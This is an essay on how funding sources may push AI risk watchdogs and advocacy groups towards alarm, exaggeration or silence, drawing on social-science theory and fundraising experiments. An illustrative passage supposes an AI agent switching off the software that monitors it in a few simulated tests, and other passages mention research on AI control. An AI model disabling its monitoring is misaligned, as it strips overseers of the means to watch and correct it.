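# How Funding Shapes the Claims of AI Risk Watchdogs and Advocacy Groups

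## Who warns the public about AI, and how are they paid?

Protest movements, research institutes, testing laboratories, children's charities, newsletters and video channels all warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI). The dangers they describe range from chatbots that give teenagers harmful advice to existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Few of these groups sell anything to the people they warn. Their money usually comes from someone else, and critics suspect that these funders shape the warnings.

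A *watchdog* is an organisation that monitors companies or governments and publishes what it finds. An *advocacy group* campaigns for a change in policy or behaviour. Many organisations do both.

### The organisations

Campaign groups try to persuade voters and politicians. PauseAI's volunteers, for example, hold protests and lobby representatives for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Research nonprofits have less direct contact with the public, which mostly learns of their findings when others quote them. One of these, Redwood Research, studies whether AI companies' methods for controlling their systems work.

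*Evaluators* test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Child-safety and consumer groups worry about AI products that people already use. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, opened a Youth AI Safety Institute in May. The institute is meant to test the AI products children use most and publish the results, modeled on crash-test ratings for cars.

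Newsletters and video channels also warn the public about AI, and may belong to one person or to a larger organisation. Drew Spartz's YouTube channel Species, which covers AI safety, has more than 300,000 subscribers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter* for readers with no technical background.

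### Five sources of money

A group's *funding model* is the mix of sources that fund it. There are five sources, which differ in who decides whether to fund the group, how soon it must ask again, and how well the funder can judge whether the group's claims are accurate.

| Source | Who decides | When the group must win the money again | What the payer can see of its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large donors | A foundation's staff or one wealthy person | At each grant round, often every six to twelve months, sometimes after several years | The full work, if the grantmaker has the time and skill to read it |
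| Small donors | Many supporters, each acting alone | With every appeal | Little beyond the appeal and news of the group's activities |
| Audience revenue | Viewers and readers, and through them advertisers and sponsors | With every video or issue, more slowly with subscriptions | Nothing before the click, and afterwards whatever other sources they happen to check |
| Company money | Executives or policy staff | With each membership fee or project | A great deal, where the claim concerns the company's own product |
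| Government money | Officials who work under grant or procurement rules | At the end of each contract | The commissioned work, which government specialists can check |

In every row, the last column is limited by what a payer can check. A payer can check a claim about how a chatbot answered a teenager last month, but even an expert donor has to judge a forecast of extinction by its reasoning, because nobody can yet compare it with the outcome.

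Redwood Research depends on large donors, meaning foundations or wealthy individuals whose grants make up a substantial share of a budget. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient Giving, whose main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, helped Redwood get started and still funds it. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned post on the newsletter Inside the Black Box, Redwood's tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop need not mean that Redwood lost a donor, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in full in the year the donor commits it, which can leave little revenue to report the next year. It does mean that Redwood's whole budget depends on very few funding decisions.

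In the same post, the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project, described a field with "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them", in which grants ran for six months and grantmakers made no contact in between. He had an obvious grievance, since Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million. But according to the post, only a few dozen people worldwide make AI safety grants, and many of them are junior. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments rising from $168 million in 2024 towards more than $1 billion in 2026. With so few people handling that much money, grantmakers may have little practical ability to check a group's claims.

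Some large gifts free a group from having to keep raising money. In 2021 the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin made an unconditional donation to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and also gives grants to others. Part of the gift serves as an endowment. According to its *Finances* page, the institute did little fundraising in 2025 and drew on such reserves to cover much of the $46.2 million it spent. The institute also says Buterin has no role in its decisions. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has a more limited form of this security. According to its *Our funding* page, seed money covers its baseline costs for five years. It is therefore more informative to know when a group next needs a large donor to renew its funding than to know only that it has such a donor.

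PauseAI is closer to the small-donor model, in which many supporters each give a little, usually in response to appeals. It lists its funding sources as donations, merchandise and grants. One December, it tried to raise €21,000 for volunteers' stipends by introducing a different volunteer every day until Christmas, and a few backers promised to match each gift. Readers of that appeal learned much more about the volunteers than about the evidence behind the group's claims. The need for money also returns quickly. PauseAI UK, a national branch, reported in one funding request that it had about three months of money left at its lowest level of spending.

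Small donors do not replace large ones either. PauseAI US (2024) asked the public for donations after it received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs, and had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Large-donor rounds may soon become more frequent. A newer programme with money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz aims to hold four a year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

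Audience revenue comes from subscriptions, advertising, sponsorship and viewer payments, all of which depend on attention. Species has the format of an audience-funded channel, but privately run channels do not have to publish accounts as charities do, so outsiders cannot easily establish its exact mix of income. Some creators also take fees from campaign groups. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter looks like an audience business but is not one. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* traces nearly half of the center's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 to Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy.

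Common Sense Media reported total revenue of $34.0 million in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. Contributions and grants provided $21.7 million, and its own services brought in $12.1 million, nearly all of it from the ratings programme. Those totals do not separate companies from other payers, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids in the Age of* describes "lucrative partnerships with tech companies" alongside grants from large foundations. The funders of its new institute include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, as well as several financiers and the Walton Family Foundation. Common Sense Media states that the institute alone controls its standards and published results, and it bars current employees of funders from the institute's advisory board.

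Companies can also fund watchdogs through membership fees. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to remove them, has technology companies as members. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere joined in 2025, according to the foundation's *How We Work With Companies*. Fees vary with a company's size and sector, according to the foundation's *Generative AI Model Providers*.

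METR has tried hardest to avoid depending too much on any single funder. It names more than a dozen donors and funds, including The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, and The Pew Charitable Trusts. It takes no money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. It receives a small share of government money through a technical contract with the European AI Office, an EU body, and support from Britain's AI Security Institute. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which a list of its cash funding would not show. It could not do much of its work without access to these models, and Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, has named the free access as one reason why the group is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

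### Alarm, exaggeration and sensationalism

To ask whether money distorts warnings, one needs words for the ways in which a warning can go wrong. Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 100 simulated office tasks, and in three of them the agent switches off the software that monitors it. A group could report this as follows:

- "In 3 of 100 tests the agent switched off its monitoring, so companies should not rely on it until its developer knows why."
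- "Give this agent access to your company and it will switch off its monitoring."
- "With no engineer in the room, the AI quietly shut down the one program that was watching it."

All of these are *alarm*, meaning a warning given to cause concern, whether or not the concern is justified. The opening sentence is only alarm. The sentence that begins "Give this agent" is also *exaggeration*, because the speaker describes the danger as larger and more certain than three tests in 100 can support, especially by saying "will". The sentence about the empty room is *sensationalism*. It may be accurate in every detail, but the speaker picked the most shocking one and left out the other 97 tests and the fact that the office was simulated.

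Whether a warning is exaggerated depends on the evidence the speaker had at the time. A careful warning can still be a *false alarm*, meaning the danger proves absent or negligible, and a reckless one can come true. Exaggeration is hard to prove against people who forecast unprecedented events because they often disagree about what the evidence supports.

### Incentive effects and selection effects

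Funding can skew what the public hears in two ways. An *incentive effect* occurs when money changes what a group says. A *selection effect* occurs when funders give money to people who already hold a view, so the public hears that view more often even though nobody has changed their mind.

Recent grant totals and public statements cannot show whether donors funded groups that were already worried about AI or caused groups to sound more worried. Suppose three of ten small research groups think an AI catastrophe is likely. If a donor who shares that fear funds only those three, they hire researchers and press officers while the other seven fade, and five years later nearly every group a journalist can find is worried. If the donor instead funds all ten, and the other seven learn to sound more worried each time a grant comes up for renewal, the journalist finds the same thing. Distinguishing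 the two cases requires statements the same people made before they were funded, or a record of what happened to groups that disappointed their donors.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that the AI company leaders who now warn of catastrophe gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, in many cases before the industry existed. If so, the wealth of those companies cannot have created the belief. The argument is weaker against a selection effect, because investors and recruits may have gathered around people who were already giving these warnings. It also leaves open whether the leaders now speak more loudly or with more certainty than they would have without the money.

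### Why the question became urgent in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, not fake. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for solving the alignment problem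 in superintelligent systems.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the post had 173 million views by 25 September, and cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. Politicians of both American parties responded within about two days. The message was not new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the post with Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since opposition to data centres had already turned many Americans against the industry when the latest post appeared.

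He also borrows Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of the *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, regardless of the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he is right. A writer for the newsletter Interconnects said more bluntly that "fear sells".

Coxon's finances suggest that his views were not simply bought. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply, a few weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing, as either a blunder or "fear marketing".

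Some critics blame public fear of AI on wealthy donors, and others blame the AI companies themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that year that wealthy donors had manufactured public distrust of AI, which he blames on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), other critics accuse AI companies of talking up danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. Drawing on a collection of more than 10,000 posts, Johnston, himself a critic of those companies, replies that accounts with ties to the AI industry and the White House drove much of the backlash, and that the accusation of paid influence applies equally to the accusers.

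## Why might funding push a group towards alarm, and why might it not?

People suspected campaigners of needing a frightening cause before the debate over AI began. In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky published *Risk and Culture*, about why Americans felt more at risk even as they were living longer. They traced much of the worry to how environmental groups keep their members together. Money played only a small part in their explanation, which implies that groups would have a reason to raise alarm even if nobody paid them to.

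### Groups that need a danger

A protest group of volunteers can't dismiss its members as a company can, or punish them as a state can. Its members joined freely and see one another as equals, so nobody has the authority to settle a quarrel, and such groups tend to split. Douglas and Wildavsky called them sects, and applied the word to environmental campaigns as well as to the Amish. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) explains their argument that a sect can keep its members by promising them a better world to come or by pointing to a danger outside. Environmental groups relied on the outside danger, and greater dangers bound their members more firmly, so global threats worked better than local ones.

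Wildavsky (1982), in *Pollution as Moral Coercion*, added a reason why the danger has to be so large. People can repair a broken machine or replace a faulty technology without changing how they live, but a threat to all human life seems to demand a different society. Such a threat is also hard to disprove, because a harm that has not yet arrived may still come. Wildavsky was not neutral, since he was advising libertarians on how to answer environmentalists and treated the increase in environmental damage as "nonexistent".

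The theory does not cover every group. Douglas and Wildavsky contrasted sects with organisations that have ranks, paid staff and members who do little more than send a cheque. They counted the Sierra Club, an old American conservation society, as one of these organisations. When it grew quickly, its older members feared for its character and outvoted its leader, who left to found the more egalitarian and more militant Friends of the Earth. If the argument carries over to AI, PauseAI's volunteers should feel a greater need for an outside danger than METR's salaried researchers do.

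The philosopher Ian Hacking reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books that September. He enjoyed its anecdotes but called the theoretical map "scanty and ill-tested". He also thought the authors paid too little attention to whether the dangers were real. One of their examples was the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, who believe that eating vegetables and then drinking milk will harm the cows. Hacking wrote that vegetables do not make the cows sick, but that most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. Dangers also change, and he thought the new arms race explained the sudden fear of nuclear weapons in the early 1980s better than anything in social anthropology.

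Douglas and Wildavsky concluded from their theory that society needs resilient central institutions. Hacking's last objection was that they could as easily have concluded that a world of fast-changing technologies needs many small sects to make people notice new dangers in time. A group that needs a danger to survive may still be the first to find a real one.

Tansey and O'Riordan read Douglas and Wildavsky as saying that groups select real dangers and emphasise them. A group that does this may give the public a lopsided picture without ever stating a figure its evidence cannot support. In the terms used for AI warnings, the theory predicts sensationalism more clearly than exaggeration, which is a narrower claim than critics of campaigners usually want.

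Later researchers tested the theory with questionnaires that sorted people by cultural outlook and asked them to rate risks. In a 1998 study that Tansey and O'Riordan describe, even the higher correlations between outlook and perceived risk reached only 0.34, and only 14% of the sample fitted one of the theory's types unambiguously. These results are weak, but the surveys measured what individuals think, while Douglas and Wildavsky were writing about what groups need, so the surveys could not show whether loosely organised groups overstate danger more than hierarchical ones do. Two other scholars had proposed measuring groups directly, for example by how often members meet and how much of their time they spend together, but admitted this would be extremely difficult in practice.

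### Who pays when the members will not

Even a group that holds together can run out of money. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) explained why we should expect this of most large groups. If a campaign wins cleaner air, everyone breathes it, including those who gave nothing. One person's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, so a self-interested person will let others pay. Olson concluded that a large group can fund itself only if it can compel people to contribute or offer them benefits that non-members cannot get. He was thinking mainly of unions, farmers and business lobbies, and wrote in a note that the theory was "not particularly useful" for philanthropic and religious organisations.

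Appeals might become alarming because a campaign group has little to offer its supporters except the feeling of having acted, and that feeling is probably stronger when the danger seems large and close. A group that can offer supporters something else has less need to alarm them. The American Association of Retired Persons and its sister body for teachers grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979 by offering medical insurance, tours and discounts.

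That example comes from *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker, 1983), which surveyed 564 national groups and found that few campaigners supported themselves this way. Among citizen groups, which anyone may join whatever their occupation, insurance commissions and direct services to individuals brought in only about 1% of revenue. Yet half of these groups had started since 1960, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's pessimism. Walker's explanation was outside money, which had helped about 89% of citizen groups get started, against 34% of groups drawn from profit-making business. In 1980 citizen groups raised 47% of their revenue from dues, publications and conferences and 43% from outside sources, mainly wealthy individuals, foundations and government. Business groups raised 89% from their own members.

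Groups with patrons don't have to search constantly for supporters. Walker thought that only two kinds of group would survive without patrons: stable associations backed by a tight commercial, occupational, ethnic or religious community, and unstable insurgents that lasted only while they could hold "some aroused segment of the public". Losing a large donor might therefore make a campaign more alarming, the opposite of what critics of donor money expect.

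Funders may choose groups that already share their views. In Walker's survey, 46% of groups that received government money wanted government to do more in society, compared with 21% of groups that received none. Walker took this as strong circumstantial evidence that agencies rarely sponsor groups that do not share their politics. But he surveyed each group only once, so he could not rule out that some groups changed their views after receiving the money.

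Students for a Democratic Society, the American student movement of the 1960s, had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966 and over 300 full-time organisers. Its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers union. The movement turned revolutionary despite warnings from some of its leaders, and when the union ended its grants, the organisation collapsed almost at once. The grants had not kept the students moderate, but without them the movement could not support a national staff while holding revolutionary views. In this case, the large donor favoured restraint.

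Wealthy individuals are the patrons most likely to back an untested cause. Among groups that had received money from them, 42% had received it as start-up funds with no other kind of patron involved, compared with 16% of groups funded by foundations and 13% of those funded by government. A new field with a few rich enthusiasts will therefore tend to reflect what those people already fear.

### Competition for donors

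Groups also compete with each other for donors. *Goodwill bazaar* (Aldashev and Verdier, 2010) models this competition. In the model, each group divides its limited time between its project and fundraising, and donors give to groups whose aims are close to their own. If total giving is fixed, having more groups leads each one to spend more time on fundraising and less on its project. Aldashev's summary for VoxEU adds that an appeal may turn someone into a donor who then gives to a different group, in which case competition can increase total giving.

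The model also allows founders to pocket some of the money. Competition makes this more tempting, because a founder who spends most of the day on fundraising has little time left for the project, so diverting the project's money does it less damage. The model doesn't include warnings, true or false, but its reasoning extends naturally to accuracy. A group that spends most of its year on appeals has less research for a false figure to discredit, so exaggeration would be more tempting where many similar groups compete for the same donors. This extension of the model still needs evidence.

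Burani and Manna (2026), in *Bad NGOs?*, find a related effect on staff misconduct. In their model, groups that compete harder for donations pay staff more for good work, and their projects improve. But all the groups improve together, so none gains an advantage, each earns less from donors, and each has less reason to spend on monitoring its employees. As a result, misconduct rises along with quality. A watchdog in this position might publish better research but check its press releases less carefully.

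Competition for funding can also change which dangers groups warn about. According to VoxDev's *How does funding influence sectoral and geographic spread of NGOs?*, causes such as child sponsorship attract more money and media attention than causes such as rehabilitation projects, and groups cluster around them. AI watchdogs could likewise cluster around whichever danger donors favour, leaving other dangers without a watchdog even if every group described the favoured one accurately.

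A group's good reputation can mislead donors as well as protect them. In 2015 the political scientist Stephen Gent and three co-authors described a "reputation trap". Donors often cannot see whether a group is making progress on a slow and difficult goal, so they rely on its reputation. Groups therefore put their effort into results that donors can see, even when those results do less for the goal. An AI watchdog can show a donor a week of headlines much more easily than a year spent finding out that a suspected danger is small. The trap favours visible work, which will often be alarming, though a published safety standard or a meeting with a minister may impress a donor just as much.

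### When the listener doubts the messenger

Groups that want a law need officials to believe them. *Merchants of Doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020) models an official who cannot tell whether a danger is high or low, and a campaign group that knows. A "moderate" group goes to the trouble of lobbying only when the danger is high, while a "radical" group lobbies whatever the danger because it wants much stricter rules than the official does. The official doesn't know which kind of group is giving the warning.

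Suppose the official starts with a belief *h* that the danger is high, and a belief *r* that the group is radical. After hearing the warning, the official should believe that the danger is high with probability

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *r*).

Suppose *h* is 30%. A warning from a group known to be moderate raises the official's belief to 100%. If there is a 10% chance that the group is radical, the warning raises belief to 81%, and if there is a 50% chance, to only 46%. A warning from a group known to be radical leaves belief at 30%, because that group would have given the same warning in any case. Making a rule takes time and effort, so the official acts only when belief passes some threshold. Enough doubt about the group can therefore block action on a real danger.

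Companies can profit from that doubt. In one of the paper's examples, officials think there is a 10% chance that a group is radical. A company pays for an investigation rigged to return a verdict of "radical" for every radical group and half of all moderate ones. Because the officials know it is rigged, that verdict raises their estimate only to 18%, but that may still be enough to stop a rule. The method requires the company to publish the result even when it clears the group. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon concede that this is a strong assumption, so they also show how a company-backed think tank can achieve the same effect. They cite a real attack of this kind, the false accusation in The Wall Street Journal in 1996 that the climate scientist Ben Santer had altered a United Nations report to deceive the public.

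In the model, a group that wants to change policy has a strong reason for restraint, since its influence depends on officials believing that it would stay quiet if the danger were low. But other groups share some of the benefit of that restraint. Officials who cannot tell AI groups apart will discount all of them when one exaggerates, so a careful group loses influence because of a careless one, while the careless group keeps all of any extra donations.

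### An invented example

Suppose a group believes, on the evidence it has, that a hazard has a 5% chance of occurring. If it says 20% in public instead of 5%, it brings in $0.3 million more. There is a probability *q* that somebody exposes the exaggeration, in which case the group loses an amount *L*. On average, exaggeration pays when $0.3 million is greater than *q* × *L*.

| Invented case | Extra income from saying 20% | Chance of exposure (*q*) | Loss if exposed (*L*) | Expected loss (*q* × *L*) | Average result |
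|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with many small donors | $0.3m | 0.2 | $0.5m | $0.1m | $0.2m gain |
| Video channel with little to lose | $0.3m | 0.2 | $0.05m | $0.01m | $0.29m gain |
| Group with one well-informed funder | None | 0.5 | $3m | $1.5m | $1.5m loss |
| Group whose funder already believes 20% | $0.3m | 0.2 | $0.1m | $0.02m | $0.28m gain |

The small-donor group gains from inflating a figure because its supporters rarely check figures and few would leave over an inflated one. The temptation would disappear only if the chance of exposure rose above 60% or the loss rose above $1.5 million. Large charities can lose that much. According to Burani and Manna, Oxfam GB lost about £16 million within months of a 2018 report in The Times that it had covered up sexual exploitation by staff in Haiti. About 7,000 people cancelled regular donations, and the British government and the European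 Commission suspended their funding. But that scandal was about abuse, and a group caught inflating a percentage would probably lose far less.

The result reverses when a group depends on a single well-informed funder. This funder reads the evidence, sees that it supports 5%, and gives nothing extra for a larger figure. A group that exaggerated would probably be exposed and lose most of its budget. The table includes two groups that each depend on one large donor, but their incentives are opposite because one donor checks the evidence and the other has already made up its mind. It is unclear how many large donors in AI can check the evidence, given how few people make the grants.

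The table assumes that a group believing the chance is 5% raises its public figure to 20% to match a funder who already believes 20%. If the funder instead gave the money to a group that sincerely believes 20%, that would be a selection effect. A funder who believes the chance is 1% would tempt an honest group with a higher estimate to understate it.

The result may change again when the funder is the company being watched. Suppose a company pays a watchdog $0.3 million a year, and the watchdog learns that the company's product has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. If the watchdog publishes, the company will stop paying. If it stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the silence comes to light, which would cost it $3 million. The expected loss from silence is $0.15 million, less than the $0.3 million a year it would lose by publishing. Outsiders can check a false statement, but they can't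 easily notice a report that nobody wrote. This pressure applies only to the funder's own products, so it gives the watchdog no reason to keep quiet about a rival, or about a distant catastrophe that the funder is happy to discuss.

These calculations ignore that many people would not publish a false figure for any amount of money, and that others would convince themselves it was true first. The $0.3 million is an assumption, since only experiments and fundraising records can show whether frightening appeals raise more money. The loss from being caught depends on how much false alarms damage trust, which also has to be established with evidence. The chance of exposure differs between claims, so the same group might be more careful about its test results, which critics can rerun, than about its forecasts.

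### What would count as evidence

A rise in warnings is weak evidence by itself that funding has influenced a group, because the danger may have risen too, as Hacking pointed out about the arms race. Any test of that influence has to compare the group's claims with the evidence it had at the time.

For groups funded by small donors, the most useful comparison is between a fundraising appeal and a technical report the group issued at about the same time. If the appeal gives a higher figure or drops the report's qualifications, and the gap widens when money is short, the group is probably exaggerating to raise funds. If the two agree even then, the prediction that funding pressure leads to exaggeration fails. For a video channel, researchers could track the wording of its titles over time. If its claims grow stronger without new evidence after its most frightening videos do best, that would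 suggest an incentive effect. A creator who made the same claims to 200 viewers is more likely an example of selection.

When a group has a large funder, its dated statements from before the first grant can help show whether the money changed its claims or the funder chose a group that already made them. Estimates that moved towards the funder's view near each renewal would suggest that the money influenced them. If a funder that can judge evidence kept supporting grantees who lowered their estimates of danger, that would count against the suspicion that it was paying for alarm.

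A watchdog's silence about a company that funds it is the hardest effect of funding to detect. Researchers can compare how many critical reports the watchdog publishes on its funders and on similar companies that don't fund it, adjusting for how widely each product is used and how risky it is. Tests that the watchdog ran but never published would be stronger evidence, as would testimony from former staff.

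Testing Douglas and Wildavsky's theory requires comparing volunteer groups with salaried ones that have similar budgets and funding sources. It would also help to watch what a volunteer group does when the danger it was founded to fight recedes. The theory implies that the group will find another danger or fall apart. If it instead announces that the danger has receded and keeps its members, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

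## Do frightening appeals raise more money?

A group that depends on small donors has a financial reason to exaggerate only if alarm brings in more money than a calmer appeal. The invented example assumed that it does, by $0.3 million. Several researchers have tested this in real campaigns by sending different messages to randomly chosen people and counting who responded. They found small or uncertain gains from negative messages. Random choice matters because groups tend to send their most frightening letters when the news is frightening, and gifts would probably rise then whatever the letters said.

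### Eleven donors against six

Around 1998, Miller and Krosnick (2004), in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, sent 9,000 letters for NARAL Ohio, the state branch of an abortion-rights group. The letters went to women who were registered Democrats but not members. A third of the women received a standard appeal. Another third received the same appeal plus a list of bills in Congress that would restrict abortion. The remaining third read instead about bills that would make abortion easier to obtain. Every letter asked for a contribution and enclosed a postcard to President Clinton for the reader to sign and send back. The post office returned 1,322 letters, which left these results:

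| Letter | Delivered | People who gave | People who returned the postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard appeal | 2,589 | 6 (0.23%) | 28 (1.08%) |
| Threat | 2,530 | 11 (0.43%) | 23 (0.91%) |
| Opportunity | 2,559 | 10 (0.39%) | 39 (1.52%) |

The threat letter nearly doubled the rate of giving, from 0.23% to 0.43%, but only 27 women gave anything, and the threat letter beat the hopeful one by a single donor. Later researchers nonetheless cite the study as evidence that threat makes people give. If the standard and threat letters worked equally well, the threat letter would still get at least as large a share of their 17 donors about one time in six. Miller and Krosnick called the result marginally significant, but they used a lenient test. They ignored the possibility that threat might reduce giving, and they accepted a 10% risk of a fluke where researchers usually accept 5%. To have an 80%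 chance of detecting a true rise of this size on the usual test, they would have needed about 13,000 delivered letters of each kind, five times as many as they had. They also published no totals for the money raised.

The experiment compared an alarming letter with a more alarming one. The standard letter opened with the claim that safe abortions were harder to obtain than at any time since Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that established a right to abortion. Miller and Krosnick had modelled it on real fundraising letters from groups as different as Planned Parenthood and the National Rifle Association, nearly all of which stressed urgency.

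Miller and Krosnick thought they had, if anything, understated the effect. NARAL had written to these women many times and they had never given, so perhaps no letter would have persuaded them. Repeated warnings may also have numbed them, which Miller and Krosnick call "threat fatigue". They had no data on this fatigue, but it led them to hypothesize that threats may recruit new members without keeping them active for long. They also relied on their earlier surveys, in which people who saw a threat to a policy they cared about were more likely to give. Those surveys asked people what they had given or would give, which is weaker evidence than records of actual donations.

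However, the threat letter produced slightly fewer postcards than the standard one. Miller and Krosnick suggested that readers who feared a hostile Congress put more faith in a lobbying group than in a president whose veto Congress could override. That may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

### Emails against Brexit

Lawall, Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues (2025) studied far more people in *Negative Political Identities and Costly Political Action*. During the 2019 British general election, a political party let them divide 89,941 of its supporters into five equal groups. One group received no email. The others received emails that differed in only a few words, with subject lines that invited them to win as supporters of the party, to win against a rival party, to win as Remainers (people who wanted Britain to stay in the European Union), or to "Stop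 Brexit". The researchers measured each group's donations from the party's payment records rather than from what people said they had given.

After seven days, 398 people who had received the "Stop Brexit" email had donated, against 352 who had received nothing. Lawall and colleagues put the increase at 15%, using rounded rates; the counts give 13%. This result, too, is statistically significant only at the 10% level. None of the other emails, including the one that attacked the rival party, did significantly better than no email. The "Stop Brexit" email had a larger lead over the Remainer email, half a percentage point on a base of about 2%, but part of that gap seems to exist because the Remainer email did slightly worse than no email.

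Although the "Stop Brexit" email brought in more donors, the group that received it gave only 2% more in total than people who received no email, a difference that chance could easily produce. Lawall and colleagues favour the explanation that people who had given before, some of them generously, did not respond. Only people who had never donated gave more often after the negative email. They found this by exploring the data afterwards, so it is less secure than the main result, but it fits Miller and Krosnick's guess that threats are better at attracting new donors than at keeping existing ones.

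These emails also probably did not frighten anyone. They appealed to a shared dislike of the other side in a dispute that had split the country, and did not describe any harm that Brexit would do. An AI campaign that asks supporters to stop the companies "gambling with our lives" draws on both hostility to opponents and fear, while one that describes how an AI agent might escape its developers' control depends mostly on fear. The British result is therefore a better guide to the first kind of campaign.

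### Calls, votes and activism

Campaign groups also want people to call officials and vote, and experiments on these actions give little more support for using fear. Levine and Kline (2019) studied action on climate change in *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism*. According to Pacific Standard's *Fear-Based Climate Appeals Can Be Counterproductive*, for one experiment they worked with an environmental organisation and bought the email addresses of about 100,000 women over 25 in May 2016. They sent a third of the women a plain message in favour of clean energy, a third a version about losses that action would reduce, and a third a version about gains.

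Levine and Kline found that messages about losses can prompt less activism than messages about gains, even when readers find the loss messages more persuasive. A group that judged its warnings by opinion polls could therefore conclude that they were working while fewer people acted on them. But the loss message was much milder than a warning of catastrophe. It told readers that with action on climate "we would be less affected by food and water shortages".

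Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson (2019) ran four telephone experiments for *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?* In the first, callers urged people to vote in the 2010 American elections, either to "improve the economy" or to "avoid job loss". In the other three, an environmental group asked likely supporters to accept a transfer to their governor's office so they could object to a planned change in pollution rules. In the last two experiments, the positive script used the phrase "clean and safe" to describe water, and the negative script used "irreversible contamination".

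| Experiment | People reached | Acted after positive script | Acted after negative script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 2010 | 17,117 | 37.2% | 38.0% |
| Carbon rule, December 2011 | 1,040 | 20.8% | 19.3% |
| Waste-pit rule, January 2012 | 974 | 20.2% | 26.0% |
| Waste-pit rule, April 2012 | 2,057 | 22.9% | 23.3% |

Overall, the negative scripts raised participation by 0.9 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the first waste-pit experiment, in January, the frightening script appeared to be a clear success, and the result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the second, in April, callers read the same scripts to twice as many people from the same list, and the advantage disappeared. Mann and colleagues found no change in politics or press coverage that would explain this, and concluded that the January result was probably luck. A campaign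 group that had run only the January test would have adopted the frightening script.

A warning may work better when it comes with a solution. *Mixing Hope and Fear Mobilizes Latino Immigration Activism* reports two online experiments that Vanessa Cruz Nichols ran with 1,001 and 1,266 Latino adults in the United States. She found that messages about immigration that combined threat with opportunity made people more willing to act. The results concern what people said they would do, so they need a field test. If the results hold, a campaign for a pause in AI development would gain more by explaining how a pause could work than by making the catastrophe sound larger.

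### Charity advertising

Charities have tested negative appeals more often than campaigners have, though usually with sadness or guilt rather than fear. *The relative effectiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed message* (Xu and Huang, 2020) combined 27 studies, with 9,298 participants, that compared appeals describing what a gift will achieve with appeals describing what will be lost without it. The average correlation between the choice of framing and an appeal's persuasiveness was 0.002, where 0 means no difference. The published studies gave a slight hint that the positive version works better. However, *Supplementary File 1. Internal and external validity assessment for included reviews*, an appendix to a wider review of research on giving, grades the certainty of the evidence "very low". The comparison is also narrow, because "your gift will save a child" and "without your gift a child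 will die" describe the same danger.

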